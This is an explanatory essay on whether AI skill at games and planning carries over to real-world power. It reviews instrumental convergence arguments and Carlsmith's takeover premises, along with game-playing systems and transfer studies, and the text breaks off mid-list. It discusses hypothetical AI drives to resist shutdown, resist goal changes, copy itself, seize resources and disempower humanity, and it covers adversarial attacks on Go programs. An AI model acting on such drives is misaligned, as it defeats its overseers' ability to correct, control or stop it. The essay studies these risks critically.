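# Does skill at games and planning carry over to real-world power, and do hardware limits hold it back?

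## The questions and the terms needed to answer them

Computer programs have played the classic board games better than any human for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, from Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. Both programs chose their moves by working out what might follow from them, as generals, company founders and candidates for office also do. This suggests that a system that plans better than any human at Go might one day plan better than any human at gaining power. That inference matters a good deal to the debate about the dangers of AI.

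The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts success at games as one sign that artificial systems could become much better than people at learning, reasoning and solving problems. An article in Scientific American warns that people who are careless about the goals they give machines could face "a kind of global chess match" against those machines.

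The inference holds only if the answer to each of three questions is yes. One, the question of ability, is whether skill at board games carries over to work that brings power. Carlsmith's examples of such work are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Even if skill at Go doesn't carry over, a system could still gain these abilities, because developers can train it on research and strategy directly. The failure would remove only one of the reasons to expect them.

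Motive is separate from skill, since a program can beat every human at Go and have no reason to seek anything beyond the board. Whether a more general system would have reason to seek money, computers or influence depends on its goals and on how much of the world it can represent.

The question of means is whether the system could get and hold power with the chips, money, machines and human help that exist. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still fall short of the best human organisations with the best tools. Some research has to wait for physical experiments, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. He is also wary of a popular comparison with chimpanzees, which holds that humans control their fate because humans are cleverer. He points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but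 have never controlled the fate of mice.

Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, divides the prerequisites for a rational takeover attempt in nearly the same way: the ability to plan towards goals, goals of the right kind, and incentives that favour the attempt. The incentives overlap with means, because an attempt is rational only if the system sees a realistic chance of success.

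### Planning, learning and power

A game here is a contest, such as noughts and crosses, whose rules determine who may do what, when play stops and who has won. Search means choosing a move by simulating what could follow from each option and comparing the results. A driver who traces three routes on a map and takes the quickest has done a small search. In noughts and crosses, a computer can search every continuation, because players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. Chess and Go have far too many continuations for that, so a program has to select which ones to examine. In either case, it needs a way to work out what position each move leads to. A simulator is a program that does this and that users can reset and run again.

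Planning is the broader notion. For Carlsmith, a system plans if it selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by its objectives, using a model of the world that links actions to outcomes. His everyday example is a traveller to New York who buys a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. By this standard AlphaGo and its successors AlphaZero and MuZero plan, but a thermostat does not. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, does. It carries out flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he cannot tell whether anything inside it represents the long-term consequences of its actions, so behaviour that looks far-sighted is weak evidence of planning.

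The horizon of a goal or plan is how far ahead it reaches, in steps or in time. Choosing a pension, for example, has a horizon of decades.

Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions followed by reward more likely. A program that gets a point for winning, for example, comes to favour the moves that led to wins. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another, such as when knowing Spanish helps someone learn Italian faster. It is narrower than general competence, because a model that does well at both chess and contract law has not shown transfer if it trained on both.

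Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Savings are an everyday form of it, because they help whether their owner wants to travel, retrain or get through a year without work. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. Neither "power-seeking" nor "options-seeking" implies a desire to dominate others, but Carlsmith remarks that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations.

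### Instrumental convergence

The usual argument for expecting a motive relies on the difference between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will pursue them.

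In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His 2008 conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), used a chess-playing robot as its example. He said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would steal resources, break into other machines to copy itself, and resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

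Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, reasoned from the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games. It also has reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. It would even resist an engineer who wanted it to value draughts as well, because time spent on draughts would leave less for chess. Nothing in the goal rules out theft or violence.

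*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the search space its programmers defined. This is true of AlphaGo, which, as Carlsmith notes, models only the Go board. The objection is less damaging to Omohundro, whose robot, unlike any existing chess program, has both a goal about chess and a model of a world that contains plugs, banks and roboticists. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different machines in mind.

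The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. Several instrumental values are convergent, he wrote, in the sense that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations. He took this to imply that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

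- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal;
- goal-content integrity, meaning the protection of its present final goals against change;
- cognitive enhancement, which improves its decisions;
- better technology, which turns the same inputs into more of what it values;
- resources, such as matter, energy and computing power.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of the goals in this literature can be classed as power. Bostrom paired the thesis with another, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily be kinder. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which would not come to see that it ought to win if it became more intelligent.

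Bostrom qualified his claims in several ways. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return but no drive to do it. He allowed that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more knowledge, and that an agent that can't gather resources easily may do better not to try. He also conceded that no one fully understood how rivals of similar strength complicate matters. His boldest claims, about unlimited acquisition of resources, concern a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition and so already has the means to acquire them.

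A small version of the effect has appeared in a game. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned strategies that depended on gaining control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith is unsure how much planning this shows.

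Bostrom infers what an agent will pursue from what would help it. Thorstad (2026) disputes this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues is the best-known attempt to give the instrumental convergence thesis a mathematical basis.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Instrumental convergence alone doesn't establish whether anyone will build such agents or whether they would succeed. Carlsmith supplies the missing steps in an argument about systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, they plan, and they have strategic awareness. A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Unlike AlphaGo, such a planner could work out about as well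 as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or stopped people from turning it off.

He also needs the idea of misaligned behaviour, which designers did not intend and which arises from a problem with the system's objectives. It is roughly like an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation.

The premises all concern the period up to 2070. Each percentage is Carlsmith's probability for a premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and the last words give the question that the premise mainly depends on.

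1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties. 65%. Ability.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them. 80%. Ability, since the incentive comes chiefly from how useful planning and strategic awareness turn out to be.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. 40%. Motive.
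4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. 65%. Motive, with some ability and means, because damage on that scale takes more than a wish for power.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. 40%. Means, and ability relative to whatever opposes the systems.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good the future of civilisation could be. 95%. None of the three; this is a judgement of value.

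The six figures multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He treats the numbers as rough. When he used low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. One reviewer judged 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

The product depends heavily on premise 5, which concerns means. With the other five figures unchanged, certainty about premise 5 would raise the product from 5% to about 13%, and a probability of 10% would cut it to a little over 1%. Ability also affects premise 2, which would weaken if planning far ahead brought little practical advantage, as the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suspect. Transfer from games is evidence about how soon and how easily developers could meet the standard in premise 1, though it is not itself a premise.

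### Five differences between games and the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that reinforcement learning mastered many complex tasks in simulation, where problems are closed and rewards precise, but that this success did not carry over to the real world. They expect a new generation of agents, learning mostly from their own experience, to go much further. Chess and Go differ from the pursuit of power in at least five ways relevant to the gap between simulation and reality.

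1. Fixed rules. A bishop moves the same way in every game. Laws, prices, alliances and technologies change, sometimes because one of the contestants has changed them, and the skills that bring power change along with them.
2. Known actions. White has exactly 20 legal first moves in chess, and a program can list the legal moves in any later position too. Nobody can write out every action open to a government or a company on a given morning.
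3. A clear score. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw. *Learning from experience* (2026), a plain-language account of reinforcement learning, credits the method's success in games to signals of this clear and unbiased kind. Power has no agreed unit, and someone who gains money while losing allies may not know for years whether the exchange was a good one.
4. Cheap repetition. A program can play millions of games against itself, and a lost game costs it a little electricity. An election or a war happens once, under conditions that never quite return. *Learning from experience* makes a related point about autonomous drones, for which it calls the ability to predict consequences without testing them in the real world a prerequisite.
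5. No outside resources. Chess players start with matching armies, and neither can buy a spare rook or hire the opponent's knight. No move on the board brings a program another chip to run on. Contestants for power can draw on whatever they are able to buy, borrow, build, persuade or steal, and they rarely start level.

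## AlphaZero and Cicero: what search needs in order to win

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a good program for studying what search needs because it took full advantage of fixed rules, known moves, a clear score and easy repetition. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that it played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training, using more than 5,000 specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it then won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

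### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of weights, which are adjusted during training. Given a position, AlphaZero's network assigns each move a probability, which is a guess at which moves are worth examining. It also estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

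The search checks these first impressions. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. One simulation goes like this:

1. Starting at the root, the search picks a move, then a reply, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network estimates the value of that position and the probability of each move from it.
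3. The search adds the position to the tree and passes the value back up the path, updating the average for every move along the way.

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. In a match it plays the move that the search has tried most often.

Much depends on how the search picks moves in step 1. If it always followed the best average so far, it might never discover that a neglected move was better, and if it tried every move equally often, it would waste most of its time on blunders. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, kept AlphaZero's constants for a later program and wrote the rule out in full. From each position, the search takes the move *a* with the highest score:

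score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The factor c equals 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) ÷ 19,652), which is close to 1.25 at first and only about 1.29 after 800 simulations. The part of the formula after Q(a) is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has tried relatively few times.

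Suppose a player has three moves and the search has run nine simulations. To keep the arithmetic simple, let 0 stand for a loss and 1 for a win. Since √9 = 3, the bonus is 3.75 × P(a) ÷ (1 + N(a)).

| Move | Probability P | Times tried | Average Q | Bonus | Score | Score one simulation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
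| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The tenth simulation goes to B. The search applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, with values taken from the opponent's side, and follows one of them to a new position. Suppose the network estimates the first player's prospects there at 0.30. B's average falls to (2 × 0.60 + 0.30) ÷ 3 = 0.50, and its bonus shrinks because the search has now tried it three times, so the eleventh simulation goes back to A.

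AlphaZero starts with random weights and learns by self-play, playing both sides of every game. Training then adjusts the network to bring its predicted values closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the share of simulations that each move received in the search. It does this by reducing (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights, where z is the result, v the predicted value, p the network's probabilities and π the search's shares. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, the network gradually learns to predict what the search would have found, and the next search starts from a better guess.

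AlphaZero depends on perfect knowledge of a game's rules, which Silver and colleagues gave it. It used the rules to work out the position after each sequence of moves, to tell when a game had ended and to score it. Without the score, the network would have had nothing from which to learn the value of a position.

The search also has to be able to restart from the same position, as it does for each of the 800 simulations it runs per move. A game of 40 moves a side needs 80 searches, or 64,000 simulations, and 44 million games of that length would need about 2.8 trillion. A company with 800 ideas for launching a product can't try each one from the same starting point.

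### What could carry over from a board game

"Skill at chess" could refer to the trained network, the algorithm that trained it, or general strategic knowledge the network acquired during training.

The trained network carries over badly to other games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a shogi network cannot play Go well. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They built networks that could handle boards of different sizes, trained each for 20 hours on one game, and then had it play another game against a network trained on that game. Moving from a small board to a larger one often worked, with win rates of up to 100%, perhaps partly because small-board games are quicker, so those networks got through more training in their 20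 hours. Between different games, most win rates were close to 0%. One exception was a network for Minishogi, a small version of shogi, which won 97% of its games at full shogi.

Another 20 hours of training on the new game often helped, particularly among games about making lines. But networks first trained on Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, often still lost heavily at ordinary Hex to networks trained only on that game.

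The algorithm has a much better record on new problems. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch, with the same settings, on nine variants of chess that each made a small change to the rules, such as a ban on castling. The same algorithm learned each new game without human help. The study doesn't show that retraining was necessary, because it didn't try the ordinary chess network on the variants. It also cites a use of AlphaZero in quantum dynamics, and *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a use of AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, in video compression. In both fields a computer can try an option, measure the result and start again.

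There is least evidence for general strategic knowledge, such as a sense of when to attack and when to wait. AlphaZero's chess network produces probabilities for 4,672 conceivable moves and a single value, none of which anyone could apply to a negotiation. Even within chess, what the network learns depends on the rules. Tomašev and colleagues give an example from a variant in which pawns advance only one square at a time. Black can put a knight on a square that would look like a mistake in ordinary chess, because there a white pawn could advance two squares and attack both black knights. The gains among line-making games come closest to showing general strategic knowledge, but recognizing rows of pieces explains them at least as well as strategic insight does.

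A superhuman chess network is therefore very weak evidence that the same network, or a descendant of it, could run a company. The algorithm's success is better evidence about what developers could build for any task with a good simulator and a clear score.

### MuZero and learned simulators

MuZero, a later program by Schrittwieser and colleagues, searches without being given a simulator. It learns one function that turns its observations into an internal state, another that predicts the next internal state and the reward after an action, and a third that supplies move probabilities and a value. The search works much as it does in AlphaZero, but on predicted states. MuZero looks up the legal moves only for the current position. The internal states need not resemble a board, because they are trained only to predict rewards, values and moves.

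MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the previous best program at 42 of 57 Atari games. At Go, its learned model still worked well in searches about a hundred times longer than those used in training. In the Atari games, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model.

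MuZero still needs an environment to practise in. A version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 39 days of non-stop play at 60 frames a second, and it could start again after every loss.

Learned models can also be inaccurate about unfamiliar behaviour, which matters for ambitious plans. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero on three simple control tasks and games and compared its predictions with what happened. The predictions became less accurate as the behaviour being evaluated moved away from the behaviour that had produced the training data, and this limited how much planning could improve on what the program already did. MuZero still works partly because its move probabilities steer the search towards familiar actions, but this also makes the search less likely to find a good strategy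 that nobody has tried.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Even with perfect rules and millions of practice games, self-play can leave large gaps in a program's skill. KataGo, an open-source Go program, trains much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network but had no access to its weights.

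The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it. They then trained another adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

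This adversary plays Go poorly. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play, so no single scale of strength can rank the three. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people later used the trick against several other leading programs.

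KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but the adversary began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of that defence and two others. In the first of these other defences, attacker and defender took turns to train for nine rounds. In the second, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table gives results for ring attacks, with a newly trained adversary for each defence. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

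| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practised on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

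The defences and more search both made attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move, but in only 4% when it ran 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible with a much larger and more varied set of attacks to train on. Further training on ring positions had not removed the weakness from the newest KataGo network they tested, which dates from May 2024.

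Self-play probably explains part of the problem. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely sees the odd positions that a different opponent would create. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that training against the current version of oneself can lead to overfitting, which means learning habits that suit the training games too closely. A record of beating strong, normal opponents is therefore weak evidence of how a program will do against opponents who play strangely on purpose, and contests for power have many of them.

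This offers only limited reassurance. People used KataGo for about three years before anyone exploited the ring weakness, and it took a specially trained program to find it. That program also needed a frozen opponent it could play repeatedly. Developers could arrange this with their own AI system, but an outsider might not be able to do so with a system somebody else controls. For the same reason, an AI system could not easily use the method on a government, which would not stay unchanged through thousands of practice attacks.

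### Cicero and the problem of other people

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power. They negotiate in private and then reveal their orders all at once. A player usually needs help to make progress, but no promise is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a program from Meta that played the game with people and exchanged written messages with them.

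Cicero combined a language model with a planner. It inferred what the other players believed and intended from its conversations with them. The planner used those inferences to choose moves, and the language model wrote messages that served the plan, for instance to win support for an attack. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

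Cicero is the best evidence here that search can help in dealing with people as well as in moving pieces. It worked because much of Diplomacy resembles chess. Once all seven players have written their orders, the rules determine exactly what happens, so a program can compute the result of any combination. The program can't be certain what the other six players will order. To help predict their orders, Meta had records of people playing the same game on the same map, including their messages, from the website webDiplomacy. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes these records in a discussion of privacy. No one has a comparable archive of people negotiating the same merger or the same coalition government over and over.

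Cicero's total score in the league also doesn't show whether it did well by persuading other players, deceiving them or simply writing better orders. Its place in the top 10% is far short of AlphaZero's superiority over human players. And in an anonymous league, a player can break a promise without facing consequences in the next game, whereas politicians and companies deal with the same people for years.

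### Language models that write the simulator

AlphaZero needed people to program the rules, and MuZero needed a lot of practice to learn them. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) got a simulator more quickly by having a language model write it.

The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, the rules of a game in plain English and records of five games. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out what each move leads to, and reports the score and whether the game is over. The researchers turned the recorded games into automatic tests. When a prediction didn't match a record, the model received the error message and revised the program, until every test passed or it ran out of attempts. Monte Carlo tree search then used the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations per move. For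 games with hidden information, the model also wrote code to guess what the player could not see.

The researchers tried this on ten games, including four they invented so that the games could not have been in the model's training data. The search matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in every game except Hand of war, one of the invented ones. In the five games with nothing hidden, it also did about as well as a search that had the true rules. The same language model therefore played better when it described the game and a search did the looking ahead. Newer language models would be harder to beat, but they should also write better simulators.

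The model had the most trouble with gin rummy. After 500 attempts, its program still got roughly a fifth to a quarter of transitions wrong, apparently because the scoring has so many stages. The search was still competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly because Gemini played the game so badly. When the researchers also removed the hidden cards from the records, the code for guessing them passed only about a tenth of its tests on new games.

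A market or a government would be far harder to simulate than gin rummy, which has complete written rules. A constitution or a stock exchange's rulebook omits much of what decides the outcome, such as which ministers trust each other. The simulator would also be difficult to test. Game records expose a simulator's mistakes because the same move in the same position always has the same effect, apart from chance events that the rules describe. An economy has a single history in which thousands of things changed together, so many incompatible simulators could fit it.

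Search would tend to make any errors in the simulator worse. It picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan can rank first because the simulator overestimates it. The danger is greatest for plans unlike anything in the records, where He and colleagues found MuZero's predictions least reliable. An unprecedented bid for control of a market would be such a plan. People would also react. If traders noticed a pattern in a rival's orders, they would trade against it, so using the simulator would make it out of date.

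Search also needs a way to judge positions before the game ends. Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write functions that estimate who is ahead. They had no correct answers to test these functions against, so they ran a tournament between them and kept the winner. Nobody can run such a tournament to compare two theories of how well placed a government is for the next decade. Lehrach and colleagues leave even open-world games with free-form text to future work.

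Some routes to power, however, have clear rules and can be retried from the start. A bidder can simulate an auction's published rules, but not the other bidders. Software suits search even better, because an attacker can install a copy of the target program, try to break into it, see at once whether the attempt worked, and restore the copy as often as needed. Of the kinds of work that Carlsmith lists as bringing power, hacking is therefore much closer to Go than persuasion or political strategy is.

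## Language models trained on games: what carries over

A single language model, unlike AlphaZero's chess network, can play noughts and crosses, solve an equation and answer a customer's email, so researchers can train it on a game and measure whether it gets better at anything else.

If a language model trained on a game also gets better at other tasks, that is transfer, and it could happen in two ways. The model might have learned a new skill from the game and applied it elsewhere. Or it might have already learned the skill from the text it first trained on, and the game only got it to use that skill more often. Researchers call this second case elicitation. Similarly, a pupil who joins a chess club and starts checking her answers may get better marks in maths without having learned any more maths.

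If models learn new strategic skills from games, harder games could produce better strategists, which would matter for real-world power. But if training on games mostly elicits skills the models already have, the gains should run out, and many other kinds of training might work just as well.

A correlation between game scores and other scores is even weaker evidence. It shows only that models that do well at one tend to do well at the other, which can happen even if no model improved at anything by playing games.

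### Three small games and eight tests

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three games and then tested them on maths, science and general knowledge. The games were noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (which has three cards and one round of betting) and Simple Negotiation (in which two players trade goods they value differently).

At each turn, the model reads a description of the game, writes out its reasoning and gives its move. It trains by self-play, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. The winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and a draw is worth 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text it wrote as the winner, including the reasoning, and less likely to produce the text it wrote as the loser.

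One complication is that the two sides may not have equal chances. The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win for that side is weaker evidence of good reasoning than a win for the other. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average of results, called a baseline, for each role in each game. After a game with result R, the baseline b and the training signal for that role are:

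b ← 0.95 × b + 0.05 × R

signal = R − b

Suppose the first player has averaged +0.4 and the second −0.4. If the first player wins, its baseline rises to 0.43 and the signal is 0.57. If the second player wins, its baseline rises to −0.33 and the signal is 1.33, so the less expected win changes the model more than twice as much. Without these baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

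The table gives average scores on eight tests, six of them in maths. The training games contained no problems from the tests. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 10.1 |
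| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% | 1.4 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in following instructions. The Llama model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and the DeepSeek model, which had been trained in reasoning, both gained far less.

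The choice of opponent also mattered. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than it did with self-play. So not every game and reward would have produced the same gains.

To find out what carried over, Liu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1, look for three patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. These are the shares that contained each pattern late in training:

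| Pattern | Example from Kuhn poker | Games | Maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case analysis | Work out the result of folding, then the result of calling | 72% | 71% |
| Pattern recognition | Use the opponent's play in earlier rounds to guess their cards | 35% | 45% |
| Expected value | With the lowest card, folding loses 1 chip and calling loses 2 | 78% | 28% |

Expected value probably appears less often in maths because most maths problems don't involve chance. The close match for case analysis is limited evidence that the pattern carried over from games. Textbooks are full of case analysis, so a model might use it in most of its maths solutions without ever having played a game. These percentages don't show how much more often the model used each pattern in maths after training than before, which is the comparison needed to judge what carried over.

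The negotiation results are the most relevant to power and the least encouraging for game training. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the base model won 15.6% of its negotiations, the model trained on all three games won 33.2%, and a model trained only on negotiation won 39.1%. But an ordinary instruction-trained model, without any game training, won 46.2%.

### Games compared with maths and code

If games are a particularly good way to learn to reason, training on them should improve reasoning more than the same amount of training on something else. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GlyphBench*. They built more than 360 game tasks, including mazes, arcade games and survival games, and drew each one as a grid of text characters with a key to the symbols. They then used the same method to train three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba: one on 100 of these tasks,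 one on 100 maths problems and one on 100 programming problems.

All the models then answered 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs. Each model had three attempts per problem. The copy trained on games got 63.48% right, compared with 62.29% for the copy trained on maths, 58.98% for the copy trained on code and 56.04% for the original model.

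The lead over the copy trained on maths is small, and it depended on how much the models could write. The figures above come from a limit of 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer. The maths copy did better with limits of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and at 16,000 the difference was too small to tell which was better. The maths copy also solved very slightly more problems at least once in three attempts. Each copy comes from a single training run, so a second run might have ranked them differently.

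The comparison may also have favoured games. The maths copy was trained on the same 100 problems throughout, whereas the game tasks could generate new mazes and levels. A larger set of maths problems might have closed the gap.

The researchers also gave the original model and the game-trained copy two kinds of harder test: math contest problems and SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real bugs in software projects so that the projects' tests pass.

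| Test | Before | After training on games | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 56.04% | 63.48% | +7.44 (6.55 to 8.34) |
| Mathematics contests | 78.55% | 78.42% | −0.14 (−2.46 to 2.19) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.60% | 7.20% | −2.40 (−4.80 to 0.00) |
| SWE-bench Pro, 576 tasks | 7.99% | 8.85% | +0.87 (−1.56 to 3.30) |

Scores on the contests and on software repair did not clearly improve, and the result on SWE-bench Verified is closer to a loss. Creus Castanyer and colleagues call these results inconclusive. Software repair is the only one of these tests that resembles paid work, and the only one in which the model has to take many steps and respond to what happens, as it does in a game. If practice at games taught a model to act well over many steps in general, its software repair results should have improved.

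### When training on a game makes a model worse

Training on games can also make a model worse at other tasks. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained an image-reading model on one category of visual task at a time and tested it on six categories. Training on a varied category, which included rotating objects mentally and completing patterns, improved its scores in all six. Training on geometry, where many tasks amount to estimating a single number, lowered its score on puzzles from 7.5 to 4.1.

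The effects were larger with games that take many moves. In FrozenLake, a player must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Training on it raised the model's score at that game from 0.3 to 97.7 but lowered its score at 2048, a game of sliding numbered tiles, from 0.2 to −2.5. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to take cautious local steps, which work poorly in 2048 because each move rearranges the whole board. Training on 2048, however, raised the FrozenLake score to 26.0.

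Training on a game usually improved the model's score at that game much more than training on a different game did. Training on Minesweeper raised the model's Minesweeper score from 1.1 to 42.4, while training on any of the other three games raised it to 7.6 at most.

Games played in conversation show similar one-way effects. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each role to imitate transcripts of successful games, without reinforcement learning. The copy trained to guide another player through drawing a grid got 20 points better at describing a grid so that someone could pick it out from three. The copy trained to describe grids got 13 points worse at guiding someone through a drawing.

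In the word game taboo, one player describes a word without using certain forbidden words and the other guesses it. Training a model in either role made it worse at the other, by 13.3 points for guessing and 12.5 for giving clues. These numbers are rough because the researchers tested on only about 20 games per role, and they describe the study as exploratory. Still, if training for one role in a simple word game can hurt performance in the other, we can't assume that skill at a board game will help with a real negotiation.

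A third kind of harm is harder to see, because the model's scores go up. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on 100 very hard maths problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the model's 32 attempts was correct.

1. The original model solved 16%.
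2. After it had imitated correct puzzle solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner, it solved 23%.
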